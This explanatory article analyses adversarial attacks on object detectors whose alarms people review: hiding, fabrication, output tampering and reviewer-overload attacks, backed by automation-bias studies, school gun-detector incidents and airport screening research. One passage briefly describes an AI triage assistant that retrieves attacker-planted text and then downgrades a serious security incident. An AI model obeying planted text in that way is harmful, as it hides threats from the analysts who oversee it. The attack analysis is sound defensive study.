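# Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Whose Outputs People Review

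## How a reviewed detection system works, and where an attacker can act

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds objects in an image and marks each one with a box, a class label ("person", "knife", "nodule") and a confidence score. Airports, hospitals, carmakers and security firms use such models. In many of these settings, a person, called the reviewer, checks the detector's output or looks at the underlying image, and can change the decision.

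Researchers have known for years that deliberately altering an image can make a model fail, and most of their work measures whether it does. In a reviewed system, the model's failure is only part of what the attacker needs. How large a part depends mostly on what the reviewer sees.

### From the camera to the decision

Suppose a camera watches a fence at night, a detector searches its frames for people, and a guard sits at a screen in another building. The detector turns each frame, a grid of pixel values, into a long list of candidate boxes. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that each entry usually holds the box's position, height and width, and a class label. Some models add a confidence score for every class and an "objectness" score, which estimates the probability that the box contains any object.

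The list has far more candidates than there are objects in the frame. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a recent member of the YOLO family, which they call the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. One of its two output branches produces 8,400 candidates per image, each with four numbers for the box and one score per class. Nearly all of them are useless, and the good ones come in clusters. A single person at the fence may get a dozen boxes, each shifted by a few pixels.

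Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It usually keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, then repeats with the highest-scoring box left. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If three boxes around the same intruder score 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62 and overlap by more than the limit, only the 0.91 box remains. Most detectors built on convolutional networks still depend on this step, according to Jocher and colleagues, whose model also has a branch that outputs at most 300 detections without it.

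The system then compares each box's confidence score with an alarm threshold, say 0.5, chosen by whoever runs the system. Only boxes that score above the threshold raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more intruders but also sends the guard more false alarms from foxes and shadows. When an alarm goes off, the frame appears on the guard's screen with the box drawn in, sometimes with a heat map overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the model's output. The guard accepts the alarm, dismisses it or asks for a closer look, and that decision determines whether somebody goes out to the fence.

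### What the reviewer gets to see

The system's designers choose between alarm review, in which the reviewer sees only the images the detector flags, and full review, in which the reviewer sees every image. This choice may matter more for security than any property of the model.

Checked baggage screening in the United States is an example of alarm review. The trade magazine Airport Improvement (2026) describes a new baggage system at one airport, where CT scanners and automated algorithms examine the bags and Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners "only receive images on alarm". Nearly 95% of bags pass with no additional screening. Officers clear most of the rest by looking at CT images on a screen, and fewer than 1% of bags need a physical search. TSA's *Checked Baggage Roadmap* calls the on-screen step the On-Screen Alarm Resolution Protocol.

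Alarm review is attractive because full review at the same airport would mean looking at about twenty times as many images. Full review is normal where a person already looks at each image for other reasons, as when a radiologist opens every chest X-ray with the software's output in the corner, or a driver watches the road while the car's detector processes the same view. A guard with forty live feeds and one alarm window is nominally doing full review, but if the guard only ever looks at the alarm window, it is alarm review in practice.

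### Hiding and fabrication

An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Nguyen and colleagues write it as x′ = x + δ, where x is the clean image and δ is the change. The attacker searches for a δ that moves the model's output away from the truth. Many attacks also limit the size of the change, often so that people will not notice it, by requiring d(x′, x) < ε, where d measures the distance between the two images. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed or displayed, that makes a detector err when it is in view. The attacker expects that people may see the patch but will not think it matters.

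A hiding attack ("object vanishing" in the survey) makes the detector miss an object. One way to do this is to lower the objectness scores of the candidate boxes. If the score for the intruder at the fence drops from 0.91 to below 0.5, no alarm goes out. A fabrication attack raises scores until the detector reports objects that are not there.

*AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending the detectors in self-driving cars, describes a hiding attack that uses an adversarial patch on a stop sign. An undefended YOLO detector tracks the sign consistently from a distance. Once the car comes within the patch's effective range, the detector suddenly loses the sign and keeps missing it, though a driver looking through the windscreen could see it the whole time.

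An attack can weaken a detection without removing it. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which concerns detectors for synthetic aperture radar images, lists "confidence drop" alongside missed detections and false alarms. In a confidence drop, the detector still finds the object but gives it a markedly low score. If the score falls below the system's alarm threshold, the confidence drop is a hiding attack. If the score stays just above the threshold, the system still raises the alarm, but a busy reviewer may dismiss it because the score beside the box is low. A wrong label can also hide an object. If the detector labels a knife as an umbrella, a system that only alarms on weapons will not raise an alarm.

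### Why beating the detector is half an attack

*Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) argues that human factors belong in the analysis of adversarial attacks. It calls an attack that fools the model "only halfway successful", because the wrong prediction still has to become the final decision. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) reaches a similar view from penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. It counts a model error as a successful attack only if an adversary has a feasible way to cause it and the error defeats the system's purpose.

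Both arguments are sound, but "halfway" overstates the protection that alarm review gives against a hiding attack. If the detector raises no alarm, the reviewer has nothing to check, so the attacker doesn't need to fool a person as well. In Allahbakhsh and colleagues' running example, which is similar but involves no images, an AI assistant that triages computer-security alerts retrieves text planted by an attacker. It then downgrades a serious incident and fails to escalate it, so a human analyst who might well have spotted the problem never reviews it.

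Some simple arithmetic makes the difference plain. The numbers are invented, for illustration only. Let h be the probability that a hiding attack beats the detector, and let c be the probability that the reviewer catches the object in an image where the detector has missed it. Then:

- under alarm review, the attack succeeds with probability h, because the reviewer never sees the image;
- under full review, it succeeds with probability h(1 − c), because the reviewer has to miss the object as well.

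With h = 0.8 and c = 0.7, the attack succeeds 80% of the time under alarm review and 24% of the time under full review.

The full-review figure depends on c, which is easy to get wrong. It is the reviewer's success rate on images where the detector reported nothing and the reviewer knows this. Testing the same person without a detector does not measure c. If the reviewer relaxes when the detector reports nothing, so that c falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. That is twice the earlier probability of 0.24, although the attack on the model is no more effective.

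In the formula for alarm review, better training for the screeners, sharper monitors and more time per image do not change h. The airport system's first- and second-chance diversion points give staff more than one opportunity to clear a suspicious bag remotely, but they do nothing about a bag that never set off an alarm. The reviewer in such a system is there to deal with false alarms. Against a hiding attack, the reviewer can only add to the attacker's chances, by dismissing a correct alarm. If that happens to one true alarm in ten, the attacker's total chance of success under alarm review is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

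In fabrication, by contrast, a flagged image reaches the reviewer under either arrangement. An attacker who wants a wrong final decision therefore needs the detector to report the false box and the reviewer to accept it. If the detector reports it with probability 0.8 and the reviewer then accepts it with probability 0.3, the attack succeeds 24% of the time. An attacker who only wants to waste the reviewer's time succeeds whenever the detector reports a false box, even if the reviewer rejects it.

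### Automation bias

The worry that c falls when the machine flags nothing comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, and later documented it in software that supports clinical decisions. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, also mentions a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Reliance, meaning accepting the output without an independent judgement, is usually efficient when the detector is good, which is why it is hard to train away.

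*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes in full the formal definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues. The definition separates omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it, from commission errors, in which they follow a machine's wrong advice. A hiding attack under full review depends on omission errors, and a fabrication attack depends on commission errors. Experiments on automation bias can therefore, with some care, substitute for the missing experiments on attacked detectors.

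*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that closely fits the arithmetic above. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with what they believed were real AI programs. The experimenters had written the "AI" results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. For the four cancers that the sham AI labelled "normal", the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% without AI to between 20.7% and 33.0% with the wrong label, depending on how the experimenters presented the result. In the terms used above, c fell from about 0.97 to between 0.67 and 0.79. For eight healthy patients that the sham AI labelled "abnormal", wrong recommendations for a follow-up scan rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

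The analysis covered only five radiologists, so the figure for missed cancers comes from just twenty readings per condition, and the study did not involve an attack. But the effect is in the same direction as in earlier work. Bernstein and colleagues cite a mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues in which readers without a computer aid recognised 46% of a set of cancers, while readers whose aid had missed those cancers recognised 21%. Outside imaging, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants failed to detect 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software.

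In the recent study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI system or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. So people do not automatically defer to machines, and a reviewer whose whole job is to check a first opinion may be on guard. This does not necessarily conflict with the result from Bernstein and colleagues, who made the comparison that matters for c, between a wrong AI and no AI. Readers could be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague and still do worse than they would have done alone.

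### Four things an attacker can change

An attacker can manipulate the scene in front of the camera, the image data, the detector's output or explanation, or the reviewer's trust or workload. For the defender, much depends on whether the attack changes the image the reviewer sees as well as the one the detector receives.

An attacker can change the scene without access to any computer, as with the patch on the stop sign. The patch has to keep working as the light, distance and viewing angle change, and despite imperfectly printed colours. *AdROD* notes that physical attacks are often imperfect and let the detector recover the object now and then. Anything the attacker adds to the scene also appears in the reviewer's image, if the reviewer has one, so a full reviewer may notice the hidden object or the odd pattern next to it.

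Changing the image data means altering pixels somewhere between the camera and the model. If the attacker alters the feed before it splits between the detector and the reviewer, both receive the same false picture. Neither can see an object that has been erased from it, so c is close to zero however alert the reviewer is. If the attacker alters only the detector's input, the reviewer still has a true picture. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) demonstrates an attack on video with much the same effect. It uses the alpha channel, the part of image data that stores transparency, to mislead the detector while human viewers perceive no distortion. A full reviewer of such a video can still find the object by looking, but has no visible sign that the detector is under attack.

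The attacker can also tamper with the detector's output without changing the image or the model, by deleting a box, changing a label, raising a score, or redrawing a heat map so that it highlights a plausible spot. Under alarm review, deleting a box has the same effect as a perfect hiding attack. Under full review, a convincing explanation for a false box can make the reviewer more willing to accept it.

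An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's trust. Fan and colleagues suggest that if the model is right for a while, people relax their checks and can then miss a large error. They model this rise and fall of reliance numerically. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that used a similar sequence without an attacker. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to the first ten correct suggestions, because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not between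 reviewers who did and didn't see those ten first.

A cruder approach is to target the reviewers' workload. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that fabricates boxes in bulk to overload non-maximum suppression and slow the detector down. A person has to review any of those boxes that reach the alarm stage. Someone with hundreds of false alarms to clear has less time for each, and the operator will be tempted to raise the threshold. Raising it makes the next hiding attack easier.

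### How little research there is

Very few studies of adversarial examples look at any of this. Fan and colleagues tried to count them, starting with the 9,275 entries from 2021 to 2025 in a well-known list of adversarial-example papers maintained by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. A keyword filter kept the 5,719 papers whose title or abstract contained at least one word from a list that included "human", "trust" and "decision-making" (they give the number of words as 15 but print 14). They then used a language model to score how similar each abstract was in meaning to short descriptions of six human-related topics, applied a cut-off of 0.4, and checked the results by hand. Nine papers remained, about one in a thousand of the original entries.

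Four of the nine concern trust in AI systems, three concern ethical and social implications, and two concern how people perceive altered images. None is in the categories for effects on decision-making, usability, or systems with a human in the loop.

The exact figure is somewhat doubtful. The keyword filter removed only about 38% of the list, leaving 5,719 papers, probably because "behavior" and "confidence" are everyday words in machine-learning abstracts. The further drop to nine depends on the similarity cut-off and on what the three authors counted as meaningful engagement. The source list draws on the preprint server arXiv, so it will miss work that appeared only in medical or psychological journals. Fan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which radiologists viewed adversarial images, yet their table has no human-related papers for 2021. The count also stops early, with only 646 papers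 from 2025 against 2,717 from 2024. Carlini's version of the list stopped updating in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation of the list.

A more inclusive count might find fifty or a hundred papers, but the share would still be around 1%. Counting differently would do less to answer Fan and colleagues' complaint about the studies that do involve people. They write that most of these studies test the person and the model separately on the same altered input, as though the person had never seen the model's answer. Such an experiment can measure how well people find objects on their own, but it cannot measure c.

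## A school gun detector and its human reviewers: Baltimore County, 2025

Accidents provide some of the evidence that the missing experiments would have. On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers drew their guns on four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed them because a gun detector had flagged one of them holding a bag of crisps. Nobody had tampered with the scene, the video or the software. Three officials had looked at the alert, decided there was no threat and cancelled it about seventeen minutes before the first officer arrived.

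### How an alert reaches the police

The detector was Gun Detect, made by the Virginia security company Omnilert. It runs on video from a school's existing cameras. The district introduced it in 2023 and had it in every school by the spring of 2024, on more than 7,000 cameras by the district's count and 9,500 according to a later state investigation. According to The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, the software searches the frames for people and the objects around them.

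*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that when an object scores above a set threshold, the alert goes first to Omnilert's monitoring staff. They discard some alerts and forward the rest to the district, sometimes with video and an enlarged picture of the suspected weapon. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody is supposed to do anything more. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

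This is alarm review with two reviewers in a row, so neither can catch a gun that the detector misses. In a separate case, a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, alleges in a lawsuit that Omnilert's system was running and failed to identify the gunman's handgun before he fired. No court has ruled on the claim.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that went on to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts for the district and fewer than four calls. Matthews points out that some of the other alerts weren't mistakes by the model, since they showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.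 Still, people who handle these alerts soon learn that the next one will probably be nothing. Research on airport screeners has measured how repeated false alarms affect people's judgement.

### From 7:04 to 7:23

The district's timeline begins once Omnilert's staff had already looked at the image and forwarded it.

- **7:04 p.m.** The alert goes out for review. Fifteen people receive it, five from the school system and ten from the county police.
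- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police department official who works with the schools review the alert and cancel it. The recipients get a text message about the cancellation.
- **7:17 p.m.** The school's principal, who has not noticed the cancellation, reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, that officer calls the local precinct.
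- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The dispatch must have come in the six minutes between the last two entries. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) retells what happened next from the students' legal complaint. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

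According to the inspector general's report, which The Banner quotes at length, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Zooming in on a phone screen "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message", according to the report. The principal told investigators that they had also tried to contact safety staff, and that they noticed the cancellation only after police said the school grounds were clear.

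The students' complaint adds that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert. If so, the officer received the suspicious picture without being told that its reviewers had already rejected it. The alert was a request to review a possible gun, but by the time it reached patrol officers, it had become a report of a person with a weapon. The police department already had information about the alert, since one of its officials had helped to cancel it and ten of its staff were on the distribution list.

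According to the complaint, the software also gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Most people would read that as nine chances in ten, but it would mean that only if somebody had checked that nine in ten alerts with this score turn out to be guns. Such a high rate is unlikely in a district where fewer than one in a hundred forwarded alerts needed the police. The published figures don't break alerts down by score, so high-scoring alerts may have been right much more often than average, but a principal looking at a phone in the evening had no way to know whether they were.

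### What the inspector general found

Contrary to the popular account, the inspector general's November 2025 report states that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". According to the report, the student, Taki Allen, was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers at an angle, and the software reacted to the position and movement of his hand. Omnilert also blamed the way the bag was lit. Allen didn't think the picture looked like a gun when police showed it to him.

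The investigators had received complaints that the software singled out students of colour, and concluded that it "did not show any bias", because it considers objects and not a person's race or gender. That reasoning does not fully support the conclusion, because a detector that takes no account of race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Ruling that out would require error rates for each group. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have called the police if Allen, who is Black, and his teammates had been white, a question that no test of the software could answer.

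The district told investigators that administrators and principals had attended in-person training before the system went live, but it produced no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not verify this. There had been only a few meetings about the alert system and no individual training.

The Department of School Safety was formally responsible for deciding how to respond to the alert, but fifteen people had the picture, and any of them could call for help. The inspector general found that the district's procedures allowed a cancelled alert to reach the police as though it were still active. Once the police are involved, the district loses control of the alert, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

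Adding reviewers who must all accept an alert makes a false alarm less likely to bring the police, but adding recipients who can each call the police makes it more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers and independent decisions throughout, that the company's staff and the district's staff each accept 30% of false detections. If the police come only when both accept, they respond to 9% of false detections. Now suppose that the district cancels an alert but twelve other people still have a copy, as at Kenwood if the three who cancelled were among the fifteen recipients. If each of the twelve has a 2% chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

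A long list of recipients is still useful, because if the reviewers wrongly cancel an alert for a real gun, someone else may spot the mistake. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, but did not specify a number. The report also recommended training twice a year for executive staff and the police, and asked staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The app might well have helped the principal, but it would not help an officer who receives a screenshot.

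The district said the report "affirms" the findings of its own review, and said it would adopt the report's recommendations. It had already retrained all administrators that month and reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. None of this changed the detector, and false alerts continued. The AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) records another police response at a school in the district, where officers again found no threat.

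### The students' lawsuit

The four students sued in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. No court has tested the allegations that follow.

In their complaint, the students allege that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert, that the principal passed it on without checking whether it was still active, and that police stopped and searched the students unlawfully. They also allege that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect, or anything like it, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations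 and training staff.

Omnilert apologised to the students and defended its design. In a statement quoted in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), the company said it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It said the school's safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes and everyone who had received it was notified, adding that "that is exactly why human review matters". The district said it could not comment on pending litigation.

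The company has a point, since a detector set to miss few guns needs people to weed out its false alarms. Whether Omnilert's own staff made a mistake depends on what their job was. If it was to reject only what could not possibly be a gun, they were right to forward an odd shape at hip height. But then the first human check offers little protection against plausible false detections, and protection depends almost entirely on the second. The claim that everyone was notified is weak, because the principal didn't notice the text message.

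The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes other remedies on its case page, *Omnilert*. It wants cancellations to go automatically into the police dispatch system, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. Showing dispatchers the cancellation seems to fit the failure at Kenwood better than more training, because they would see it whoever calls, even if the caller hasn't read it. This still depends on the caller saying that the report came from the detector. The group would also require the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation, which could delay or block the police response if they had cancelled an alert about a real gun.

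### A clarinet in Florida

Seven weeks after the Kenwood incident, on 9 December 2025, a detector from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The boy was wearing camouflage and carrying a clarinet. He held it "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to a police report obtained by WKMG News 6 (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*, 2025). Human reviewers confirmed the potential threat and alerted the police (Reason, *Brickbat*, 2025), and the school went into a "Code Red" lockdown.

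According to Zalaznick's extract from a Washington Post report, *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, an officer searched classrooms and found neither the person nor any sign of a disturbance. Dispatchers, who had looked more closely at the flagged image, then told him that the rifle might be a band instrument. WKMG News 6 instead credits the discovery to officers who reviewed the security cameras.

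In Baltimore County, the district's reviewers made the right decision, but it did not reach the people responding to the alert. The Florida reviewers made a wrong decision that did reach responders, and people further down the line corrected it when they looked again. This suggests that the evidence was in the image all along.

The Florida error may have been automation bias, since the reviewers knew that the software had already identified the object as a weapon. But a long dark object at a boy's shoulder, above camouflage clothing, might also have fooled people who didn't know about the alert. To find out, somebody would have to show such people the same image and count how many saw a rifle. The dispatchers' second look doesn't settle the question, because by then an officer had searched the school and found nothing, which gave the dispatchers a reason for doubt that the first reviewers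 didn't have.

### From accident to attack

The two incidents show that a false detection can bring armed police into a school despite human review. They are not evidence that anyone has ever caused this on purpose. They are also weak evidence of how often it happens, because the Baltimore County district has received thousands of alerts since 2023 and only those that end with drawn guns or a lockdown make the news.

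An attacker's chance of success could be higher than the accident rate, because an attacker can choose the moment and try more than once. It could also be lower, because the attacker has to convince people as well as fool the model. In both accidents, the object looked somewhat like a gun to people too, but many adversarial examples don't. If a pattern makes the detector report a gun where a reviewer sees only a printed T-shirt, the reviewer can cancel the alert in seconds.

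Kenwood shows why that may not be enough. The earlier formula for a fabrication attack multiplied the probability that the detector reports the false object, f, by the probability that the reviewer accepts it, a. That formula holds only if a rejected alert goes no further. If a rejection has some probability t of failing to reach the people who act, the attack succeeds with probability f × (a + (1 − a)t). With f = 0.8 and a = 0.3, as before, and the invented 22% from above for t, the probability of success rises from 24% to about 36%. Even with a perfect reviewer (a = 0), the attack would succeed about 18% of the time.

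## Airport X-ray screening: how alarms and rare targets change what people find

Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's school district needed a call to the police. A share that low is normal when a detector looks for something rare. Airport screeners also look for rare things, searching X-rays for guns, knives and bombs, often with software that draws a frame around anything suspicious. Psychologists have spent two decades measuring how rarity affects people who search baggage images. Several of their experiments gave people the kind of wrong or missing alarms that an attacker would want to cause, though no attacker was involved.

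### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 100 of them contain a target. The detector flags 90% of the bags with a target and 5% of the clean ones. That gives 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones (5% of 99,900), so under 2% of the alarms are real. Even a decent detector produces mostly false alarms here, because clean bags outnumber the others by 999 to 1.

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real. The absence of an alarm is far more reliable than an alarm, since only ten of the 94,915 bags that raise no alarm contain a target, or about one in 9,500. A screener who cleared every bag, with or without an alarm, would judge roughly 99.9% of the bags correctly but miss all 100 targets.

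Real equipment can do worse than this. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hättenschwiler and colleagues on advanced explosives detectors for cabin baggage, which catch 75% to 90% of explosives and have false alarm rates of 6% to 20%. With the lowest detection rate and the highest false alarm rate, the same 100,000 bags would produce 75 true alarms and 19,980 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 250 would be real. Computed tomography (CT) scanners could soon bring the false alarm rate below 5%, but it would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms in the example to be real.

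### People miss what they rarely see

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a detector. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Radiologists and professional baggage screeners show the effect too.

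People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that searchers become less willing to answer "present" as targets get rarer, which lowers both their hits and their false alarms. They also decide sooner that no target is present, and look directly at fewer of the objects in each image. So they see some targets without reporting them and never look at others.

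The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven later experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried, among other things, making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that helped was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on each answer, but this also produced more false alarms.

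Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later test in which Wolfe's group gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags. Banned objects were plentiful in the fourth set and scarce in the others. The screeners did better in the fourth set and kept some of the improvement in the fifth. Practice could explain part of this, since the fifth set came after four others.

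The rarity of a particular item also seems to affect how often people find it. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 "ultra-rare" items, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have less at stake than professionals, and some of the ultra-rare items may have been harder to see, but the gap is very large.

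Under full review, rarity lowers c, the reviewer's chance of catching what the detector missed, even without automation bias. Under alarm review, the relevant rate is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged bags that contain a target. In the example above, the detector raises the rate of targets from 0.1% of all bags to 1.8% of flagged bags, but 1.8% is still close to the 1% at which Wolfe's volunteers missed four times as many targets.

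### What the machine's frame does to a search

Several groups have tested whether screeners use automated alarms sensibly, and on the whole they do. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports an experiment in which 122 airport screeners did a simulated X-ray task with explosives detectors of varying quality. A detector that was good at telling explosives from harmless objects helped a lot where screeners did less well unaided, but detectors added little where screeners already did well. How often screeners went along with an alarm depended on its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when that share is below half, which by the arithmetic above is the case at practically every airport.

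How much a detector helps also depends on the screener's experience. Tests at two international airports found that experienced screeners were good at spotting improvised bombs without a detector, and that the detector helped them only with bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job benefited substantially with both. Chavaillaz and colleagues compared students with professional screeners in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* and also found that novices gained more from the machine's advice. They suggest that experts may use the advice to confirm a judgement they have already made, while novices let it guide them. If so, a wrong alarm should mislead novices more than experts.

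The 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues is the closest to an attack because it deliberately put alarms in the wrong place. The analysis covers 99 professional screeners, who each judged 534 realistic colour images and had 15 seconds per image. Of these images, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated detector was meant to detect only explosives. It correctly drew a frame around 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group, all 32 wrong alarms fell on bags with no prohibited item. For another, they all fell on bags that contained a gun or knife, but the frame was around something else, which the researchers call a miscue. For a third group, the wrong alarms were split evenly between the two kinds.

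Screeners in the two groups that saw miscues missed more knives, with a difference of about 8 percentage points across conditions. The effect was smaller and less consistent for guns, which are easier to see. Screeners may have missed more because people stop searching once they have dealt with the frame. They recognised many of the miscues as wrong and still overlooked the knife, so they had not simply believed the machine.

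An attacker who could add a false box to a bag's image might therefore draw attention away from a real weapon. This is an inference, since the experimenters placed the frames by hand and nobody was trying to deceive the screeners, but the screener sees a frame in the wrong place in both cases. The experimenters expect a larger effect in real work, because 24% of their images contained a target and real targets are much rarer. Earlier studies also found larger effects, although they used black-and-white images, in which items are harder to tell apart.

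The same experiment gives a rough value for c. Depending on the group, screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs. Even if they accepted all 48 correct frames, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 bombs that the detector missed. This is encouraging for full review, but no group worked without a detector, so the experiment can't show whether the lack of an alarm made screeners more likely to miss those bombs.

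In ordinary screening, people and machines seem to miss different things, which is the main argument for using both. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* reports an expert's re-examination of 33,819 security images, 8,627 of which should have been rejected. The human inspectors had wrongly cleared 840 of those (9.7%) and the detection model 339 (3.9%). The expert recorded no image that both had wrongly cleared. That zero is suspicious, and may partly reflect how hard it is for an expert to find items that both the inspectors and the model missed. The model also wrongly rejected about 20% of the harmless images, compared with about 5% for the inspectors. A hiding attack makes the model miss items the attacker chooses, and inspectors may not be as good at catching those.

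### Answering alarms and trusting silence

A reviewer has to decide whether to act when the detector raises an alarm and whether to stop looking when it doesn't. Human-factors researchers call trust in the alarms "compliance" and trust in their absence "reliance", which is a narrower sense of "reliance" than accepting any output unchecked. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed targets to reduce only reliance.

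Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials that counted, the gauge left its safe range (a failure), and the student had to press a key. One group had no help, and a second had a perfect spoken alert. A third had an alert that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A fourth had an alert that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

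Students took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a true alarm from the false-alarm-prone alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect alert. Students with no alert took 0.91 seconds to respond to the same failures. The false-alarm-prone alert mainly slowed students down. They still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge themselves, but they also wrongly agreed with 35% of its false ones.

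False alarms also reduced students' trust in the alert when it was silent. Students in the false-alarm group had no reason to look at the gauge at those times, because their alert never missed a failure. Yet even then they did worse on the joystick task than the perfect-alert group, which suggests that they were looking anyway. Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations, one of which is that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone.

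If false alarms make reviewers distrust the detector when it raises no alarm, a large number of them could make a hiding attack harder under full review, because reviewers would look at more of the raw images. This takes extra time, though, and a screener with a queue has little to spare. Under alarm review, the distrust doesn't make a hiding attack harder.

The participants were students at a computer, eight to a group, with a failure in every second trial. There is also evidence from air traffic controllers doing their normal work, who receive a conflict alert when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, note that some collisions have been partly blamed on the "cry wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms lead people to ignore true ones or respond to them late. The conference version, *Conflict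 Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), examined radar records around 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond to them. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

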